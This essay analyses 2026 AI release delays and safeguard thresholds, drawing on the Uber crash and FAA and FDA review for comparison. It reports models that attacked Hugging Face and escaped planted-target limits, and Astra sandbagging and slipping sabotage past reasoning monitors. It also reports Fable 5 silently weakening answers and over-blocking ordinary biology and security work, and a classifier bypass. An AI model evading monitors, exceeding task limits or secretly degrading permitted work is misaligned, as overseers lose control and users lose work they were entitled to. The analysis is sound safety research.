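In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, wasn't involved, but the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, along with other reinforcement learning on its latest models. It used the time to isolate its research computers better and expand its monitoring.

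On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

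The company would also delay the release. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about this voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risk.

By August 18, OpenAI had resumed some training, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it had added:

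1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a concern.
4. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

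OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run it. Reinforcement learning requires running the model many times to produce answers for scoring. If a training run normally takes 30 days and running the model accounts for 70% of the computing, monitoring would add 14% (0.7 × 20%), so the same chips would need about 34 days.

Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). This was a bold claim, since the company had reported a few dozen incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview that spring.

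OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of OpenAI's models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release.

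OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but wouldn't create working attacks (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, and other defenders could apply later.

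The large run that OpenAI held until August 28 was for future versions of Astra, so holding it probably did little to delay the September launch. Customers waited 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but some of that wait would have happened anyway because OpenAI hadn't given a release date.

### Did the delay make Astra safer?

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is considerably safer than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first result below comes from *Path to Astra* and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

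| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when testers used tricks to get forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a block by a second, supervising model | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
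| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Users get the asking-first instructions by default, so the last row is closer to what they would experience. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, and failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

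The absence of failures in these tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a model that attacks the planted target 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never attacking it in 300 tests. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that passing these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere.

Astra is worse in one respect, because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges this decline. The decline matters because OpenAI spent part of the delay building monitors that read the model's reasoning.

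Comparing Astra with Sol can't show what the delay achieved, because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also changed the data Astra first learned from, how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, and how it trained the model to resist tricks. It must have chosen at least some of that data well before August.

Suppose Sol fails a test 20% of the time and the released Astra fails 4%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The delay accounts for 1 of those points if Astra as it stood on August 7 would have failed 5% of the time, and 11 if it would have failed 15%. OpenAI could measure the delay's effect by running the same tests on a copy of Astra saved in early August.

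Even that comparison would miss much of OpenAI's work in August. A large part of that work improved the safeguards that surround the model in normal use, but OpenAI ran most of these tests without those safeguards. To measure the improvement, it would also have to test the complete system before and after the changes.

OpenAI reviewed the Hugging Face attack and believes the safeguards it already had for customers would have prevented it. If so, the most urgent improvement in July was to give the research computers comparable protection, which did not require making the model itself safer.

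### What the companies gave up

OpenAI probably lost little revenue by holding back GPT-2, since it eventually gave the model away. The delay mainly hurt outside researchers, who waited nine months for the full version unless they worked with one of OpenAI's partners.

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. It has not published an estimate of the lost revenue. It also promised partners up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it would value them at customer prices ($25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens) rather than at the cost of running the model.

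Many programmers and mathematicians with no interest in hacking had to wait for Mythos Preview because it was also good at breaking into computers. The model solved 93.9% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and scored 97.6% on a mathematics olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6.

Defenders outside the program also went without the model. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organizations. It's unclear how much wider access would have helped. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that models find, so more searching might mostly have added to the backlog.

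OpenAI gave up research time, computing power and some of Astra's usefulness. It says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it hasn't quantified either. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using other services, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

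### Publicity and scarce chips

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities. Fortune (2026) wrote that the fear of Mythos might be justified, but that fear is also effective marketing. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that such claims create buzz, but still expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, gave outside evidence that the danger was real. He said the security reports people were producing with AI had suddenly gone from obviously wrong to useful. But he was talking about AI tools in general, so his experience also makes Mythos Preview seem less exceptional, which somewhat weakens the case for withholding that one model.

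Publicity was probably a welcome side effect of Anthropic's restriction rather than its main aim. Anthropic could have started selling the model soon after the April headlines, but it kept the restriction for nine weeks and still limits who can use the least restricted versions. OpenAI's announcements about Astra also advertised a powerful model, but they reminded readers that other OpenAI models had just attacked another company, which seems unlikely to attract customers.

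A shortage of computing power is a more plausible explanation for part of what Anthropic did. Large models are expensive to run, and if Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve everyone, it gave up fewer sales than it seems. But a shortage doesn't explain why it allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, or why newer partners had to meet security requirements before they got access.

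Lack of capacity explains even less about Anthropic's later restrictions. Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the original price, but still offers it only to vetted organizations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). It sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit its help with hacking and biology. Since the public can already use the underlying model, lack of capacity can't be the reason most customers don't get those abilities.

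A shortage of chips would have been a reason to do less monitoring for Astra, since OpenAI's monitoring uses a lot of computing power. Pausing training may have freed some chips for other work, which would have partly made up for the delay, but the paused research was still held up.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* addresses the cynics' harder question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Its answer starts with economics, and Anthropic certainly had a strong financial reason to open access. But safety could still have been a main reason for waiting until the safeguards were ready. The quick release suggests that Anthropic would accept only a limited loss. The same is probably true of OpenAI, which launched Astra two days after concluding that it was Critical.

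## Setting how readily a system brakes, stops or refuses

Anthropic and OpenAI each widened access to a dangerous model by adding automatic checks on what it would help with. Anyone who builds an automatic check has to choose its threshold, the level of suspicion at which the system brakes, stops or refuses. Uber set a high threshold for hard braking in its self-driving test cars, and in 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian. Anthropic set a low threshold for Fable 5 in June 2026, which sent many harmless questions to a weaker model.

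### When to act

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. Only the ratio matters, so the company has to decide how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one death, but it doesn't have to put a price on a life.

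The rule assumes that acting prevents the harm completely. If braking would only halve the harm, M should be half as large. The rule also assumes that the system can estimate p, which is often the hardest part.

### Why most alarms can be false

Take an invented AI service that receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

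- dangerous requests flagged: 99% of 100 = 99
- harmless requests flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

About 99% of the alarms are false, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more alarms than the dangerous requests do.

Blocking all the flagged requests may still be the right policy. Each has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is justified whenever that chance is above about 0.1%. The policy will be unpopular, because nearly everyone it affects asked a harmless question.

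The company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold and accepting more misses, or by building a better classifier. A classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests would cut false alarms to about 1,000 without missing more harmful requests. Building one takes time, so a company that wants to release its product now has to choose a threshold for the classifier it has.

### Uber's one-second delay

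On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, and died at the scene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
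|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected her and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her |
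| 1.2 | 43.2 | It recognized that she was in the SUV's path and that steering around her was no longer possible, and suppressed hard braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software never recognized her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to expect jaywalkers, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for them and its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. For more than four seconds the software predicted no collision, so a lower braking threshold would hardly have helped.

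Uber's threshold for an emergency mattered in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the SUV's maximum in good conditions, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

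Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme maneuvers for no reason. Such maneuvers can be dangerous as well as uncomfortable. Over the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these rear-end collisions, but they suggest that F was well above zero.

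It is much harder to defend the decision not to brake when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. By then the software had spent a second confirming the danger, and a pedestrian's chance of survival depends heavily on the speed of impact.

The limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered. The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 meters away when the software recognized the emergency. Even if the SUV had started braking immediately, it would have needed more than a second to reach the maximum braking it was allowed, and it would have hit her at a little over 30 mph instead of 39. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

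### Relying on one operator

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving. Both companies said their systems were incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no means of prioritizing conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the SUV to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

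The only remaining protection was the operator. In fall 2017 Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time.

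The threshold formula shows why Uber's design could have seemed reasonable. Suppose again that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but that the company expects its operator to catch 95% of the hazards the software fails to brake for. The expected harm from a miss by the software falls to about 5 times that of a false alarm, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 17%. If the operator is watching television and catches none of these hazards, the threshold should still be 1%.

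Uber had some warning that its operators weren't always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors seldom looked at the video from inside the cars. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The problem was not new to the industry. Google had abandoned its highway product years earlier after watching similar video.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board accepted that a brief delay in braking might be reasonable in an experimental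 system that makes mistakes, but it objected that Uber had removed several protections at once and added too little in their place.

The report doesn't identify who approved the braking design. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for assessing those risks, in addition to other duties.

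Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When tests resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's safety systems stayed on, because Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. The software no longer delayed braking, and it would brake hard even if braking could only reduce the impact. It also kept the record of an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for the possibility of jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

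To make these changes, Uber gave up nine months of self-driving tests on public roads, then limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, down from 45 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But a car at 25 mph has more time to check a hazard and needs less distance to stop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

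Anthropic chose to accept many more false alarms when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had withheld Mythos Preview from the public that spring, and it wanted to offer similar abilities in most fields without offering them to attackers. It used classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice.

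A fallback model reduces the harm from false alarms, which justifies a lower threshold for intervening. Suppose that refusing an innocent user does 10 units of harm, giving them a weaker answer does 2, and missing a harmful request does 10,000. The system should then refuse a request when the chance that it is harmful exceeds about 0.1%, but if it can pass the request to a weaker model instead, the threshold drops to about 0.02%.

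Anthropic deliberately blocked requests that it considered probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger than in any previous launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

The effect on security professionals depended on their specialty. Anthropic planned to block anything that mainly helps attackers, such as ransomware. It also planned to block penetration testing, in which an organization hires someone to try to break into its own systems, because a criminal could make the same request and the classifier can't check who authorized the work. It would have preferred to allow lower-risk tasks, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but it blocked a large share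 of them as part of its safety margin. It intended to allow ordinary debugging and log analysis, with some false alarms.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it believed the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Useful and dangerous research can look very similar. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so it decided to give biologists weaker answers and release Fable 5 to everyone else sooner.

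Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Many biologists and security workers must have had higher rates, because the average includes people who never ask about either subject. The figure also doesn't show how many of the affected sessions were harmless. If 5% of sessions triggered a fallback and one session in 1,000 was dangerous, at least 98% of the affected sessions would be harmless. Anthropic hasn't said how many were dangerous, so the real share could be different.

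Some evidence suggested that the strict settings worked. Fable 5 made no progress in a set of hacking tests with the classifiers on, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around the safeguards. Outsiders who did try, in a bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours, found no method that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

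Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

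### The limits users couldn't see

Fable 5 had a fourth restriction, on work such as building the infrastructure to train large AI models. For these requests, Anthropic originally had Fable 5 itself give a weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

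Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also competes with those developers, and its terms already barred them from using Claude to build rival models, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety.

Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it gave much more credibility to the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while holding back everyone else's.

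Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The real share was probably lower, since organizations that train AI models tend to be heavy users, but the restriction could still have disrupted their work.

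On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for cybersecurity and biology (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company explained, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives, but it called this "the wrong tradeoff".

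Anthropic had reduced the number of false positives but made each one more harmful. A researcher who sees a notice can use another tool or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on bad advice or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. Other users also have less reason to trust the model, because they can't rule out that it has weakened their answers too. Anthropic warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers, which seems acceptable in exchange for telling people what happened.

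### The order of June 12

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government effectively took Fable 5 offline because it thought the safeguards were not strict enough. It sent Anthropic a letter barring the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, letting a foreign national use a model counts as exporting it, even inside the United States, and the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

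The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says other technology executives also warned the administration. A Commerce Department official who testified to Congress declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role, according to S&P Global.

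*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told beforehand of a national security threat. Anthropic said the letter did not detail the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. These accounts could all be partly true, since officials may have spent hours on the phone without showing Anthropic any written evidence.

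Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or legal basis, so outsiders had little evidence for checking these claims.

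Anthropic's main defense was that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the request fell inside the safety margin, so although the classifier failed to block something Anthropic wanted it to block, the failure did very little harm.

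If those tests are right, the Amazon report alone was a poor reason to withdraw the model. But officials may have worried about what else a similar technique could unlock, and one successful bypass is some evidence of others. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

### Back online with a stricter classifier

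The government let a group of US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

It's unclear how much the stricter classifier improved safety. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong and the technique revealed nothing new, the stricter classifier may have done more to settle the dispute than to stop attacks.

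The suspension limited users' access to Fable 5 far more than the classifiers had. For about 18 days the general public could not use the model, though Opus 4.8 remained available. If use is steady, sending every session to a weaker model for 18 days affects as many sessions as rerouting 5% of them for 360 days. The classifiers' effect is slightly smaller than this comparison suggests, because a session with one fallback can still use Fable 5 for everything else. A British member of Parliament said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model when it went offline.

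### Has the price fallen?

Anthropic made its biology classifier much less restrictive in early August. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests in testing. Most of the improvement was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

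Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity restrictions with the next version, Fable 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though it still may not write code to exploit them. If the comparison is with the stricter classifier from June, some of the reduction also reverses an earlier increase.

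Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards still have a low threshold and are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic gave the model a wide safety margin because it is better at hacking than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine security tasks. Some users also pay for false alarms, because when the biology classifier blocks a request before the model has answered, Anthropic charges for both the blocked request and the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

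Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, gives a rough measure of the remaining loss. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. Chance may explain some of the gap, but a lower score is expected because Opus 4.8 completed any task that the cyber safeguards blocked. The loss on an ordinary programming project is probably smaller, unless the project involves security.

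These figures show that false alarms have become less common, but not whether the classifiers have become more accurate. A company can cut false alarms by 85% just by raising the threshold, though the classifier then misses more of what it should catch. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on dangerous and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give a miss rate. Anthropic also made all of the measurements itself.

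How much computing the classifiers use is even less clear. Anthropic describes them as smaller than the main model, so they should need fairly little, but the announcements for Fable 5 and 5.1 don't give a figure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring Astra takes about 20% of the computing needed to run the model, but this is a poor guide to Anthropic's use because it covers a different system that also investigates suspicious behavior during training.

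More users are encountering these checks. Anthropic now runs similar classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which may pass higher-risk security requests down to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's main solution for professionals is to vet them and give them a version with fewer restrictions. The base-rate example shows why this can work. If only one in a million requests from vetted users were dangerous, instead of one in 10,000, about 0.01% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. That is well below the 0.1% threshold, so the company should let those requests through. This depends on knowing who the users are, and in June Anthropic couldn't establish even their nationality.

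## Who can stop a release: review bodies and their powers

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 was unusual because outsiders seldom stop an AI release that a company's managers have approved. More often, a review body considers the decision, such as a committee of managers, a regulator's staff or a panel of outside experts. Some of these bodies can block a product, while others can only advise.

Five features largely determine what a review body can do:

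- independence: whether its members answer to the people who want the product released
- access to evidence: whether they see the test results or only a summary
- power to stop: whether their refusal binds anyone
- disagreement: who decides if they can't agree with each other or with management
- protection for dissent: whether someone who objects risks their job

The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can matter as much as their skill. Suppose two executives review each release separately, and each wrongly approves a dangerous release 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10% of the time. If either can stop a release, only 4% of dangerous ones get through (0.2 × 0.2), but 19% of safe ones are blocked. If stopping a release requires both to object, only 1% of safe ones are blocked, but 36% of dangerous ones get through. The difference between the two rules would probably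 be smaller in practice, because two people at the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

### Boeing employees who check Boeing's aircraft

The FAA lets some manufacturers check parts of their own designs. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's employees who do the checking are called authorized representatives. They stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA:

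1. The manufacturer proposes which safety rules apply to a part and how it will show that the part meets them.
2. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate.
3. The manufacturer's engineers test the part, and an authorized representative judges whether the results satisfy the rule.
4. The FAA relies on that judgment when it certifies the aircraft.

The FAA used to appoint Boeing's representatives individually, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them. They could see the evidence and refuse to approve a part, but they depended on Boeing for pay and promotion.

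In November 2016, about four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of respondents said they had encountered potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey covered Boeing's certification work in general, so it doesn't show that anyone was pushed to approve MCAS. People who had felt pressure may also have been more likely to answer. If only half the representatives responded, and they included everyone who had felt pressure, the true share would be about 20%. Even that would be high for a system that relies on individual employees to say no to their employer.

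The fear of reporting is at least as worrying. If 29% of representatives would stay silent about a defect and only one of them knows about it, there is a 29% chance that the FAA never hears about it. If three know and their fears are unrelated, the chance that all three stay silent is about 2%. The real chance is probably higher, because people with the same managers are likely to be afraid of the same things.

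More independent representatives might not have stopped the MAX, because a reviewer whose job is to check compliance has little basis for rejecting a dangerous design that complies. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new representative, and a manufacturer's supervisors may not interfere with the representatives' work. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features. This last requirement addresses the MCAS problem most directly, because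 Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its certification unit and left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. It alleged, among other violations, that an employee outside the unit had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft didn't comply.

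The FAA has also taken some work back from Boeing. From 2019 it issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself. In the same month it proposed the fines, it agreed to let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, every other week.

### The FDA's reviewers and advisory panels

A manufacturer can't sell a high-risk medical device until the FDA itself approves it. The agency's engineers, physicians and statisticians receive the manufacturer's full study reports and can ask for more data. Manufacturers' fees pay for part of this work, but a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its device.

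FDA reviewers only make a recommendation, which their managers can reject even when the reviewers have evidence for their objections and are independent of the manufacturer. In 2008, FDA managers cleared Menaflex, a knee implant made by ReGen Biologics, although reviewers had repeatedly objected that it wasn't equivalent to existing devices. The agency later investigated the decision and announced in 2010 that it shouldn't have cleared the implant.

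For some devices the FDA also consults an advisory panel of outside experts. The panel usually meets in public, hears from the company and the FDA's reviewers, and votes on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Industry and consumer representatives take part without voting.

The panel's vote isn't binding, but it influences the FDA's decision. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found in 2019 that the FDA had gone against about 22% of its drug committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. The rate for device panels may be different.

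Since 2012, the FDA has had to record significant differences of opinion and how it resolved them when it explains an important decision about a medical device. This record makes it harder for a manager to overrule a dissenting reviewer quietly, though it doesn't give the reviewer a veto. A company that disagrees with the decision has 30 days to ask a more senior official to review it.

### Who decides at three AI companies

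AI companies give the final decision on a release to their own executives or internal councils. The table compares these decision-makers with the aviation and medical reviewers. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on the safety frameworks both companies published in 2025.

| Reviewer | Independence | Evidence | Power to stop | If they disagree | Protection for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
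| Boeing's authorized representatives | Boeing employees | Test results for the part | Can refuse to approve it | The FAA can decide | Ban on interference by supervisors |
| FDA reviewers | Government employees | Full study reports | Recommend only | Managers decide | Written record of major disagreements |
| FDA advisory panels | Outside experts | What the company and FDA present | None | Members vote, then the FDA decides | Votes recorded in public |
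| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company executive and employee | Full risk report | Yes | No published rule | Anonymous reports, ban on retaliation |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company employees | Internal test results | Recommends only | Chief executive decides, board can reverse | Whistleblower law |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Company employees | Internal safety case | Can withhold approval | No published rule | Whistleblower law |

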